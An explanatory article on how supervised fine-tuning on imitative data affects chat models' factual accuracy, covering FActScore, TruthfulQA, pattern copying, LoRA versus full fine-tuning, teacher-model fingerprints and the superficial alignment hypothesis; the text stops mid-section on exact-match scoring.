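# How fine-tuning on imitative data affects the factual accuracy of chat model answers

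## How chat models learn to answer, and how accuracy is measured

A chat model is a language model that answers questions and follows instructions in conversation. Developers make one by taking a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and training it further on example answers written by people or by a stronger model. This is called supervised fine-tuning. The example answers are called imitative data because the model learns to reproduce them token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). In doing so, it learns how long an answer should be, how to organize it and how confident to sound. It applies these habits even to questions on subjects it has learned very little about.

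Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on 3,468 conversation openings with answers written by volunteers, and then asked it for a biography of Maja Jager. Jager is a Danish archer, born in 1991, who won the individual world title in 2013. The model's four-paragraph answer described a Swedish singer, born in Stockholm on 17 March 1989, who sang in church choirs, won the Swedish edition of *The Voice* in 2013, came tenth at Eurovision the same year, released albums in 2014 and 2016 and worked with the Swedish Red Cross. An automatic fact-check found one true statement in the answer and 21 false ones, but a reader who had never heard of Jager would have had no reason to doubt any of them.

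### From predicting text to answering questions

In pre-training, a developer adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting each token in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. The resulting base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of the RLHF Book, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a base model may continue with "What is the capital of Germany?" because lists of questions are common in text. After fine-tuning, the model replies that the capital is Paris.

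Supervised fine-tuning pairs a prompt $x$ with a target answer $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ and adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model assigns to the next token of the target, given the prompt and the earlier part of the target. The loss is small when the model assigns a high probability to every token of the target. Pre-training uses the same loss. The main change in fine-tuning is that developers usually leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so that the model learns to write answers rather than questions.

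One volunteer's answer shows what the formula leaves out. Asked what dark matter is, the volunteer correctly wrote that it makes up about 85% of the matter in the known universe. Becker and colleagues asked the base model for this figure in five different wordings, twice each, and all ten replies gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy. If "85" is a single token and the base model gives it a probability of 0.001 at that point in the sentence, the loss on the token is $-\ln 0.001$, or about 6.9. A model that knew the figure and gave it a probability of 0.9 would have a loss of about 0.1. The pull on the token's score during training has size $1 - p$, so it is about ten times as strong for the model that lacks the fact.

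The formula does not account for whether the figure is true or whether the model could have known it. "I am not sure of the percentage" would also score badly, because the volunteer did not write it. Dark matter is not an unusual case. Becker and colleagues ran the same check on all 39,853 claims in the volunteers' answers that call for knowledge, and the base model could not consistently recall 20.6% of them. They argue that training a model on claims it cannot consistently recall teaches it to guess.

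### Where the target answers come from

People wrote many of the early training sets. Volunteers wrote the answers for Open Assistant, the collection that Becker and colleagues used, and the software company Databricks produced a human-written set called Dolly. Most of the answers in LIMA, a set of about 1,000 examples, came from community sites such as the question-and-answer forum Stack Exchange.

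From early on, developers also used answers from stronger models. Alpaca, an open model released in March 2023, was trained on answers from OpenAI's InstructGPT, and Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. Training a student model on a stronger teacher's outputs is called distillation, and it has since become common practice. According to the RLHF Book, human-written sets of about 10,000 examples were state of the art soon after ChatGPT appeared, but large synthetic sets now work best on most tasks. A recent example is Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that its 7-billion-parameter chat version was trained first on about 2.3 million reasoning traces from two other models, then on about 2.2 million examples that drew on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

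The writer of a target answer, whether a person or a model, has different knowledge from the model being trained on it. A volunteer can look facts up in an encyclopaedia, and a larger model may have retained details that a smaller one did not.

Developers can carry out the training in two ways. Full fine-tuning updates all the model's weights. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them: for a weight matrix $W$ it learns two thin matrices $B$ and $A$ and uses $W + BA$. With a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 8, the rank that Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, chose, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers in place of 16.8 million. (Ghosh and colleagues reserve the abbreviation SFT for full fine-tuning, though LoRA training is supervised too.)

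Most chat models then go through more training. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) gives the usual order as supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning, and then reinforcement learning. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and training strengthens those that earn a high reward, for instance by passing an automatic check. The model that invented a career for Maja Jager had gone through supervised fine-tuning only, so it shows what that stage can do by itself. A finished commercial model may well behave differently.

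### Counting true claims

Long answers usually mix correct and incorrect statements. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that 40% of the sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT contained both supported and unsupported information. They therefore split each answer into atomic claims, short statements with one piece of information each, and checked every claim against a source, in their case Wikipedia. For example, they split one sentence about Ylona Garcia's television appearances into eight claims. Wikipedia supported four and did not support two, and the annotators marked the other two irrelevant because they depended on the unsupported ones.

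Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that the source supports. FActScore averages it over a model's answers:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported}], \qquad \text{FActScore}(M) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,[\,f(M_x) \mid M_x \text{ responds}\,].$$

$A_y$ is the list of claims in the answer $y$, and $M_x$ is the answer of model $M$ to prompt $x$. The condition at the end limits the average to prompts that the model answers. By this measure, ChatGPT scored 58.3% in 2023 on biographies of 183 people, and its score fell from about 80% to 16% as the people became more obscure.

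Precision takes no account of coverage, the number of supported claims that an answer contains, and it does not penalise refusal, an answer in which the model says that it does not know or declines to reply. Take three possible answers to a request for a biography:

| Answer | True claims (coverage) | False claims | Factual precision | Score if refusals count as fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
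| Ten claims, eight of them true | 8 | 2 | 80% | 80% |
| Four claims, all true | 4 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | undefined | 100% |

The ten-claim answer ranks first on coverage by a wide margin, but the four-claim answer beats it on precision. The refusal makes no claims, so it can't be ranked on precision unless refusals count as fully correct, in which case it ties for first.

Suppose one model gives these three answers to three different prompts. The original FActScore excludes the refusal and averages 80 and 100 to get 90. Becker and colleagues use a version that counts refusals as fully supported, which gives 93.3. Pooling all the claims before dividing gives 85.7, since 12 of the 14 are true. If the model had also refused the first prompt, all three scores would be 100, but coverage would fall from 12 to 4.

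The effect is large in real results. Becker and colleagues trained a second model on the same volunteers' answers, rewritten to remove claims that the base model could not recall, and asked both models for 500 biographies. On their version of FActScore, the second model scored 76.4 and the ordinary one 34.1. But this version gives refusals full marks, and the second model refused 252 times, which contributed 50.4 points, while the ordinary model refused only 4 times. Leaving refusals out, as the original definition does, makes the scores roughly 52 and 34. That comparison still slightly favors the second model, because it had declined the harder half of the list. On the 248 people whom both models described, about 56% of the second model's claims were true, compared with 49% of the ordinary model's, but the second model gave fewer true claims per answer (10.3 against 14.7). Its refusals were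 mostly well placed, since for 224 of the 252 people it declined to describe, fewer than 40% of the ordinary model's claims were true. The second model therefore deserves its higher score, but most of that score came from refusals.

Min and colleagues advise reporting the share of refusals and the number of claims per answer alongside FActScore. In their tests, the 7-billion-parameter versions of Alpaca and Vicuna both had a precision of about 40%, but Alpaca made about 17 claims per biography and Vicuna about 46. Alpaca therefore made about 10 false claims per answer and Vicuna about 27. Counting hallucinations per answer makes Vicuna look much worse than Alpaca, even though their rates per claim are about the same.

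All these numbers also depend on the checker. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had people with full access to the internet judge 786 claims from biographies. FActScore's automatic verdicts agreed with theirs only 70% of the time, mainly because it uses a single Wikipedia page. The page on the actor Lanny Flaherty, for example, does not include the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, so FActScore counts a correct claim about the director as an error. A checker that searches the web when Wikipedia fails agreed with the human judges 89% of the time. Checkers can also accept false claims. Becker and colleagues note that theirs accepts vague claims, such as that a singer has released several albums, even when the singer does not exist. A difference of a few points between two models therefore means little when different teams have checked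 them in different ways.

### Copied falsehoods and copied manner

A model can also give wrong answers because it imitates false claims in its training text. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is highly likely given that text. It tests models with 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. The largest GPT-3 model repeated the claims that cracking your knuckles a lot may lead to arthritis and that smashing a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. The best model tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. "No comment" counted as truthful here too, so Lin and colleagues also recorded how informative the answers were. Larger models were generally less truthful, perhaps because they are better at learning the misconceptions in human text.

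Those results are now out of date. In January 2025 the benchmark's makers reported, in *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, that the most capable models were now the most truthful on it, and that the strongest model they tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to the human level. A high score is also weaker evidence of truthfulness than it might seem. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) could distinguish many of the correct answers from the incorrect ones with a simple classifier using only six surface features.

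The biography of Maja Jager contains a different kind of error. Many web pages repeat the story about the mirror, but it is hard to imagine one claiming that a Danish archer represented Sweden at Eurovision. The model learned from its training answers to write like somebody who knows the subject, with a date of birth, a breakthrough, a discography and some good works, and it invented these details. Ghosh and colleagues divide such copying into tone imitation, which reuses tokens from the training answers, and style imitation, which copies their length, structure and detail. Cleaner data would help against the myth about the mirror, but not necessarily against invented biographies, since a model could learn to write four assured paragraphs about a stranger even if every sentence the volunteers wrote were true. This copied manner casts far more doubt on the accuracy of fine-tuned models than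 copied myths do.

*Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026) likewise finds that a model can avoid common myths and still be prone to fabricating facts in open-ended answers. Becker and colleagues' results for their two models support this. Among the people both models described, the one trained on the rewritten answers made 8.0 false claims per biography, against 15.6 for the other, yet their TruthfulQA scores were nearly level, at 55.5 and 54.4. Some of the contrast between the two measures may come from the format, because Becker and colleagues used the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA, in which a model can neither refuse nor write less.

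## What a model copies from its training answers

Ghosh and colleagues introduced the term "pattern copying" to describe how a model learns to reproduce the characteristics of its training answers. Their study, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2024, examined what fine-tuning changes in a base model and whether the changes make its answers more accurate. They tested five models: Meta's Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral 7B, and Microsoft's Phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion parameters. Most of the results concern Llama 2.

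The training answers came from LIMA, Dolly and three larger sets. Alpaca has 52,000 answers, MedInstruct has 52,000 medical answers made in a similar way, and Tulu-V2-Mix pools 326,000 examples from many open collections. Ghosh and colleagues also cut the larger sets down to 1,000 examples to see how much size matters. They usually trained each model both with LoRA and with full fine-tuning.

They then gave the models 800 instructions from just-eval-instruct, a test set that mixes factual questions with mathematics, coding, role-play and creative writing. The medical models also answered 216 medical instructions. GPT-4 Turbo graded every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement. Four people with doctorates in science or engineering also checked answers by looking up each factual phrase in several sources, but only for two side studies. The comparison of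 LoRA with full fine-tuning uses only GPT-4 Turbo's grades.

In tone imitation, a model can reuse harmless openers from its training answers, such as "However", but it can also reuse their content. One fine-tuned model, when asked for a template for a first-person LinkedIn summary, wrote that it was a computer graphic specialist and the co-founder and COO of Studio Roqovan. Those details came from a training answer to "Who is Taehoon Oh?"

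A Llama 2 model trained on LIMA's long, thorough answers imitated that style. When asked who created the Superman cartoon character, it named Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster, then added the sale of the rights and the voice actors and exact release dates of a 1941 film version and a 1996 version. The human experts rated this answer accurate, although the model gave 30 August as the 1941 release date and the first of that year's cartoons came out on 26 September. Across the datasets, models trained on longer answers tended to give longer answers, and Ghosh and colleagues found that shortening the LIMA answers before training reduced the false statements.

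### Comparing a chat model with its base, token by token

To see which words fine-tuning had changed, Ghosh and colleagues used a method from Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. It needs a chat model and the base model that it came from, and it goes as follows:

1. Give the chat model an instruction and let it answer, always taking its most probable next token.
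2. At each position $t$ of the answer, give the base model the same instruction and the answer's first $t-1$ tokens.
3. Record the probability that the base model gives to every possible next token, and compare these with the chat model's probabilities.

The comparison yields three numbers for each position. The base probability is the probability that the base model gives to the token the chat model chose. The base rank is that token's place in the base model's list, from most to least probable. A token with rank 1 is unshifted, one with rank 2 or 3 is marginal, and one with a rank above 3 is shifted. The third number, the KL divergence, compares the two sets of probabilities as a whole. In one common form it is

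$$D_t = \sum_{v} P_{\text{chat}}(v)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{chat}}(v)}{P_{\text{base}}(v)},$$

where the sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models agree completely and grows as they diverge.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) includes an answer from the chat version of Llama 2 to a question about the total price of several dozen pastries. The answer begins, "To find the total cost of the pastries", and the table gives the first six words. The base model's first choices are real, but the probabilities and ranks are made up to show the method.

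| Chat model's token | Base model's first choice | Base probability | Base rank | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To | ## (a heading mark) | 0.01 | 9 | shifted |
| find | solve | 0.25 | 2 | marginal |
| the | the | 0.90 | 1 | unshifted |
| total | total | 0.60 | 1 | unshifted |
| cost | cost | 0.80 | 1 | unshifted |
| of | , (a comma) | 0.20 | 3 | marginal |

Suppose that at "find" the chat model gives a probability of 0.80 to "find", 0.10 to "solve" and 0.10 to everything else, while the base model gives them 0.25, 0.50 and 0.25. Treating "everything else" as one option, the KL divergence is $0.80\ln(0.80/0.25) + 0.10\ln(0.10/0.50) + 0.10\ln(0.10/0.25)$, or about 0.68. At "the", which the chat model gives 0.95 and the base model 0.90, the divergence is only about 0.02.

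Lin and colleagues ran the comparison on 1,000 instructions with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version. The chat model's token was the base model's first choice at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The shifted tokens were mostly words that open or organize an answer or decline a request, such as "Here", "However" and "cannot". Most words that carried information were unshifted.

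Ghosh and colleagues found much the same for LoRA. It caused small shifts, mostly in openings and in style words such as "typically", and training on more examples hardly changed their size. Full fine-tuning caused much larger shifts, in words of every kind. LoRA's divergence was high in the first 5% of tokens in each sentence and then dropped sharply, while full fine-tuning's divergence stayed more even. Larger models shifted less under both methods.

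Fine-tuning can change an answer even where its tokens are unshifted, as the pastry example shows. On its own, the base model added the three prices per dozen and answered $203. The chat model multiplied each price by the number of dozens, added the results correctly and answered $694. Even when given the chat model's working, the base model's most likely next token was an 8 where the chat model wrote the 6 of 694. The correctness of the total therefore depended on a single token, which counts the same as "To" in a percentage of shifted positions.

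The base model's predictions also depend on the chat model's preceding words, and language models tend to continue in the style of the text they are given. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) found that when one model took over a conversation that another had begun, its reply moved towards the first model's style by 6.52 logits (units of log-odds) on a neural network's score, without any training. Rewriting the earlier turns in a third model's style moved the reply towards that style. Some of the base model's agreement with the chat model late in an answer must come from the same effect. The token comparison is good at finding where a chat model departs from its base, but it can't show what the base model would have answered alone.

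Ghosh and colleagues also searched the training data for the words that full fine-tuning had introduced. They found about 81.2% of the words that began with a shifted token and 66.7% of those that began with a marginal token, and concluded that the model had borrowed these words. But a large collection of English answers contains most common words anyway. If 80% of the unshifted words also occur in the data, the 81.2% figure is not evidence of borrowing. Ghosh and colleagues give no figure for unshifted words, and they did not search a dataset that the model was not trained on for comparison.

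The size of the dataset matters here too, but the paper identifies the dataset inconsistently, as Alpaca (52,000 answers) in the text and LIMA (1,000) in the figure caption. The gap between 81.2% and 66.7% fits the idea of borrowing, but the shifted tokens might simply include more stock words. The experts traced false phrases to particular training answers, which is better evidence. *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, a theoretical study, also hypothesizes that the reuse of phrases helps to explain why fine-tuning strengthens some kinds of hallucination.

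### LoRA against full fine-tuning

The most striking result in the study is that LoRA with 1,000 examples beat full fine-tuning with 326,000 on factuality. These are GPT-4's average factuality grades, out of 5, for Llama 2 models trained on Tulu-V2-Mix:

| Model size | LoRA, 1,000 examples | LoRA, 326,000 | Full, 1,000 | Full, 326,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 3.48 | 3.72 | 2.13 | 3.35 |
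| 13 billion | 3.76 | 4.05 | 2.57 | 3.33 |
| 70 billion | 4.25 | 4.43 | 3.12 | 3.75 |

LoRA with the small dataset outscores full fine-tuning with the large one by 0.13 points in the smallest model, 0.43 in the middle one and 0.50 in the largest. The 0.13 lead is small by the paper's own standards. Giving LoRA 326 times as many examples raised the same model's grade by 0.24, which Ghosh and colleagues describe as no significant improvement.

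They say full fine-tuning gets lower grades because it replaces reliable knowledge from pre-training with less reliable knowledge from the new answers. If so, more training data should do more harm. It did on Alpaca, where the fully fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model's grade fell from 2.46 with 1,000 examples to 2.07 with 52,000. On Tulu-V2-Mix, however, more data raised the grade at every model size, by between 0.63 and 1.22 points.

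The medical comparison is weaker than the paper suggests. According to the main text, LoRA models trained on 1,000 general examples did better on the medical questions than models fully fine-tuned on 52,000 medical answers. In the appendix, however, the 7-billion-parameter medical model scores slightly higher on factuality than its LoRA counterpart, 4.37 to 4.35. The 70-billion-parameter LoRA model leads 4.56 to 4.21, but all five of the medical model's grades in that comparison are identical to those of the 13-billion-parameter medical model, which looks like a copying error.

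There is also some reason to doubt GPT-4's factuality grades. It received only the instruction and the answer, with no sources to check them against, and it gave all five grades in one reply, so an answer's clarity and helpfulness may well have raised its factuality grade. Lin and colleagues, who designed this grading method, had people check it. The checkers approved 94.1% of GPT-4's explanations, and their choices between pairs of answers agreed with its judgments 87.8% of the time, but neither figure is for factuality alone. The average also covers role-play and creative writing, where there may be few facts to get wrong.

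In one result from the appendix, Phi-1.5 scored 4.02 for factuality and the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 3.57, both after LoRA fine-tuning on 10,000 Alpaca examples. Phi-1.5 is a tenth of the size, and its makers trained it largely on synthetic text in the style of textbooks. It seems more likely that GPT-4 gave higher scores to the textbook style than that the smaller model knew more. Ghosh and colleagues avoided crowd workers for their human studies because such workers tend to reward the style of an answer without checking its facts, and an automatic grader could easily do the same.

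The training settings are a bigger problem than the grader. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights, and Ghosh and colleagues used the same rate, 0.00005, for both methods. In *Dissecting Learning and Forgetting in Language Model Finetuning*, Zhang and Wu (2024) searched for the best rate for each method. For Llama 2, they chose 0.000003 for full fine-tuning and 0.0001 for LoRA. Ghosh and colleagues' rate was therefore about 17 times Zhang and Wu's rate for full fine-tuning and half their rate for LoRA. Zhang and Wu trained on medical abstracts, so their rates may not be the best ones for chat answers, but a single rate is unlikely to suit both methods.

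After full fine-tuning on Dolly, Mistral 7B scored 1.27 for factuality and 1.32 for clarity, on a scale that starts at 1. With LoRA, it scored 3.45 and 3.83. A model that has lost some facts should still write clearly, so the low scores suggest that the full fine-tuning run failed. They are therefore not evidence of how full fine-tuning affects knowledge when it works.

Results from other chat models built on Llama 2 support the same conclusion. Lin and colleagues had GPT-4 grade Vicuna 7B, which its developers made from Llama 2 by supervised fine-tuning alone, on the same 800 instructions. It scored 4.33 for factuality, while the best 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that Ghosh and colleagues trained scored 3.72. The gap is only a rough guide, because different versions of GPT-4 may grade differently. But Ghosh and colleagues also report that Meta's own chat version of the 7-billion-parameter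 model beat all the models they had fine-tuned. Lin and colleagues found that only 5% to 7% of Vicuna's tokens were shifted. Supervised fine-tuning evidently need not change the whole answer or lower the grades so much.

LoRA probably protected these models from harsh training. The grades can't show whether it would still be more accurate than full fine-tuning at a well-chosen learning rate. They also can't show how much knowledge either method destroyed, because the appendix has no grades for the base models. A direct test would be to ask a model about the same facts before and after training. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) does this by setting aside facts that the base model reliably knew and testing the fine-tuned model on them.

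### Style changes quickly and facts slowly

Zhang and Wu's main experiment gives a firmer reason to think that a model learns style before facts. They further trained GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2 on up to a million abstracts of biomedical papers. To track style and facts separately, they had ChatGPT rewrite 1,000 abstracts so that only one feature changed. One version kept the facts but made the language casual, so that a definition of a rare tumor began, "So, there's this thing called myeloid sarcoma". Another kept the academic language but made the facts false. Human checkers found that about 95% of the rewrites followed the instructions.

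The shift towards academic style is then the change, over the course of training, in

$$\log \frac{p(\text{academic})}{p(\text{casual})} \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log p(x_i^{\text{academic}}) - \log p(x_i^{\text{casual}})\right],$$

where $x_i^{\text{academic}}$ and $x_i^{\text{casual}}$ are two versions of the same abstract and $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the text. The same formula with true and false versions measures the learning of facts.

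At the start of a text, the models took on most of the new style within 1,000 to 10,000 training abstracts. The effect was strongest in about the first ten tokens, which fits the shifts Ghosh and colleagues found at the start of sentences. The models learned facts more slowly and about equally at every position, and this learning accounted for only a small part of the total change in their predictions. Adding some Wikipedia text to the training data only slightly weakened the bias towards academic style.

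Zhang and Wu found that Llama 2 shifted towards academic style about as much with LoRA at its lowest rank, which trains less than 0.1% of the parameters, as it did with full fine-tuning. On the large training sets, though, the model learned far fewer facts with LoRA. This would explain why 1,000 examples were nearly enough for LoRA in Ghosh and colleagues' study, because it had little capacity to learn anything beyond style, and style takes few examples to learn. Zhang and Wu also found that a higher learning rate strengthened the bias towards the training style without speeding up the learning of facts. Full fine-tuning at too high a rate could therefore produce the kind of heavy copying that Ghosh and colleagues describe.

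These were documents rather than answers to questions, and the measurements cover the probability of given texts, not the accuracy of what a model writes. Style and content also overlap, since a technical term belongs to both. But Zhang and Wu saw the same broad pattern with legal texts and customer reviews, and the results of an experiment on chat models are consistent with it.

In that experiment, Chen and colleagues changed only the base model's last layer, which turns the model's internal state into scores for the next token. They trained this layer to match the chat version's probabilities. The resulting model reproduced the chat model's behavior almost perfectly over the first ten or so tokens of an answer, but less closely after that. A shallow change is therefore enough to make a base model open an answer like a chat model, but some of what follows, such as adding up the price of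 the pastries correctly, takes a deeper change.

### Fingerprints from a teacher model

The models that Ghosh and colleagues trained all date from 2023 and had no preference tuning or reinforcement learning, so their factuality grades are a poor guide to current models. The study's findings about style have held up better, because researchers have since found traces of teacher models' habits in newer student models.

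Fingerprints are features of a text that let a classifier identify which model wrote it. Human readers can easily see some of them. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) reports on 200 answers from each of several teacher models. Llama 3.3 70B used numbered "Step" headings in every answer, about seven per answer, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in a third of its answers. A student model trained on such answers may copy the headings and phrases along with the solutions.

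Some copied patterns are harder to see. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) examines sequences of parts of speech, such as a determiner followed by an adjective and a noun. Student models kept some of the sequences their teacher used often, and these were the most useful features for identifying the teacher. This copying is more abstract than imitating tone, since a student can keep the grammar of a sentence while changing every word in it.

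In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) compared closely related models while removing obvious cues and paraphrasing the text. They still detected fingerprints in distilled models, and even in different LoRA adaptations of one base model. So training a small number of added weights is enough to make a model's writing recognizable, as Zhang and Wu's results suggest.

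A recognizable style does not prove that a model copied it from its training answers. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained models on exactly the same data and could still tell their texts apart. Differences in size, training settings or even the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices made during training) were enough to make the texts distinguishable. To show copying, a study has to match the student's habits to those of a particular teacher, as *Who Taught You That?* does. It also has to rule out that the student is echoing text in its prompt, since a model can pick up another model's style from the conversation alone.

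The absence of a teacher's stock phrases is also weak evidence that a student model didn't learn from that teacher. According to *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, a carefully written prompt template can keep such phrases out of the training answers. The student could then learn from the teacher without, for example, saying that it will solve the problem step by step.

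## The view that fine-tuning passes on manner and not knowledge

According to one influential view, a student model that copies its teacher's headings and phrases picks up very little of its teacher's knowledge. On this view, the base model already has almost all the knowledge that the chat model will use, and fine-tuning only teaches it what an assistant's answer looks like.

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls this the superficial alignment hypothesis. The paper proposes that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment, its word for the training that turns a base model into an assistant, teaches the model which "subdistribution of formats" to use with people. A base model can continue a forum quarrel, an exam paper or an encyclopaedia entry because its training text contained all of them. On this view, fine-tuning makes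 the helpful, well-organized answer the default and leaves the model's knowledge unchanged. Zhou and colleagues drew a testable corollary that a rather small set of examples should be enough if the model only has to learn a format.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, a family of open models from Meta, on 1,000 examples, or about 750,000 tokens. Meta's paper *LLaMA* (2023) reports 1.4 trillion tokens of pre-training text, nearly two million times as much. Zhou and colleagues wanted varied questions and uniform answers, so they removed Stack Exchange answers that were in the first person or shorter than 1,200 characters, changed "This article" to "The following answer" in pages from the how-to site wikiHow, and wrote 200 answers themselves in a consistent tone.

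Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with its rivals on 300 prompts. They judged its answer at least as good as that of GPT-4 43% of the time, Google's Bard 58% of the time and OpenAI's DaVinci003 65% of the time. It also tended to beat a LLaMA model of the same size trained on Alpaca's 52,000 answers. In a side experiment with a smaller model, using up to 16 times as much training data did not improve the helpfulness grades that ChatGPT gave the answers.

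The clearest evidence that fine-tuning selects abilities a model already has comes from a result on conversation. None of the 1,000 training examples was a dialogue, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in live conversations. Zhou and colleagues then trained a new model with 30 dialogues added. It failed on 1 of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. Thirty dialogues can't teach a model much about conversation, let alone about the world, so the model must have had most of the ability already.

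None of these tests checked facts, however. In one conversation printed in the paper, LIMA plays a scientist with a time machine and looks forward to seeing Neil Armstrong take the first step on the Moon. A few turns later, it describes the scene in a well-written passage that gives the correct time of the first step, 10:56 p.m., but has Buzz Aldrin step out before Armstrong. The user had asked for fiction, but nothing in the request called for swapping the astronauts, and LIMA had already named the right one.

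### Getting the manner from a prompt

If fine-tuning only selects a format, a good prompt should be able to select it too. Lin and colleagues tested this with URIAL, a fixed text of about 1,000 tokens that goes before every question to a base model and leaves its weights unchanged. The text describes a helpful and honest assistant and gives three sample questions with answers in ChatGPT's manner. These answers typically restate the question in a friendly way, work through numbered points and end with a summary.

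These are GPT-4's factuality grades, out of 5, on the 800 instructions that Ghosh and colleagues later used:

| Base model | Simple template | URIAL prompt | Fine-tuned chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 3.14 | 4.16 | 4.26 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | not given | 4.50 | 4.29 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 3.78 | 4.65 | 4.54 |

The prompt recovers about nine-tenths of the gain from fine-tuning in the smallest model and does better than fine-tuning in the other two. With only one sample answer, the 70-billion-parameter model matched the chat version's score of 4.54. Lin and colleagues conclude that the knowledge was already in the base models, though they accept that coding, mathematics and work as an agent may still need training.

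The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 has the same weights, and so the same stored facts, in the table's first two columns, yet its factuality grade rises by a full point. Some of that gain must be real, because a base model without examples often repeats the question or drifts off topic, and the prompt keeps it on topic. But its clarity grade also rose by a point and its engagement grade by a point and a half, and GPT-4 graded the answers without sources to check them against. When Lin and colleagues instead used sample answers in a plain style, without the description of the assistant, the factuality grade was only 3.56. The experiment supports the hypothesis by showing that fine-tuning isn't needed for a high grade, but it is much weaker evidence that the answers were accurate.

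### Imitating ChatGPT

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained their own imitation models to find out what such models learn, and compared graders' opinions of them with their results on a test of facts. At the time, Vicuna's developers reported that their small open model had reached about 90% of ChatGPT's quality, and many people in the industry expected such copies to eliminate the big companies' lead.

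"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" fine-tuned GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion, on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens. The broad training set combined about 50,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection, and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on the chat platform Discord. A separate, targeted set contained 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions that people typed into Google.

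About 70 crowd workers compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer. They rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The style measures in the table partly explain these ratings. The first three columns compare a 13-billion-parameter model's answers with ChatGPT's, before and after broad training. The last column compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, which gives a rough ceiling on similarity.

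| Measure | Base LLaMA | 20 million tokens | 150 million tokens | ChatGPT again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Gives a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

By 150 million tokens, the imitator used lists almost as ChatGPT would have done. It had the tone after 20 million. Its factual scores went the other way. On Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31%, the results were as follows:

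| LLaMA model | Before fine-tuning | After broad imitation | After targeted imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 17% | 10% | 22% |
| 13 billion | 20% | 15% | 27% |

Broad imitation lowered both scores and did not raise accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, or on HumanEval, a programming test. A larger base model improved results on all three. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that the imitators had learned ChatGPT's style but not its content, and that developers who want more accurate open models should build better base models.

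The targeted result seems to weaken considerably the view that fine-tuning passes on only manner. Fine-tuning on just 6,000 examples closed 7 of the 11 points between the 13-billion-parameter model and ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues accept that a model can imitate a particular skill far more easily than it can match ChatGPT in general. If the 6,000 answers taught the model facts that it used in the test, fine-tuning did pass on knowledge. But there is a simpler explanation, which also casts doubt on the drop after broad imitation.

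### What an exact-match score leaves out

Natural Questions is scored by exact match, which ignores capitalization, punctuation and articles but otherwise requires an answer to be identical to one of the listed answers. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) gives a typical failure. When a model is asked where the band One Direction is from, "London, England" is marked correct, but "One Direction are from London, England" is marked wrong.

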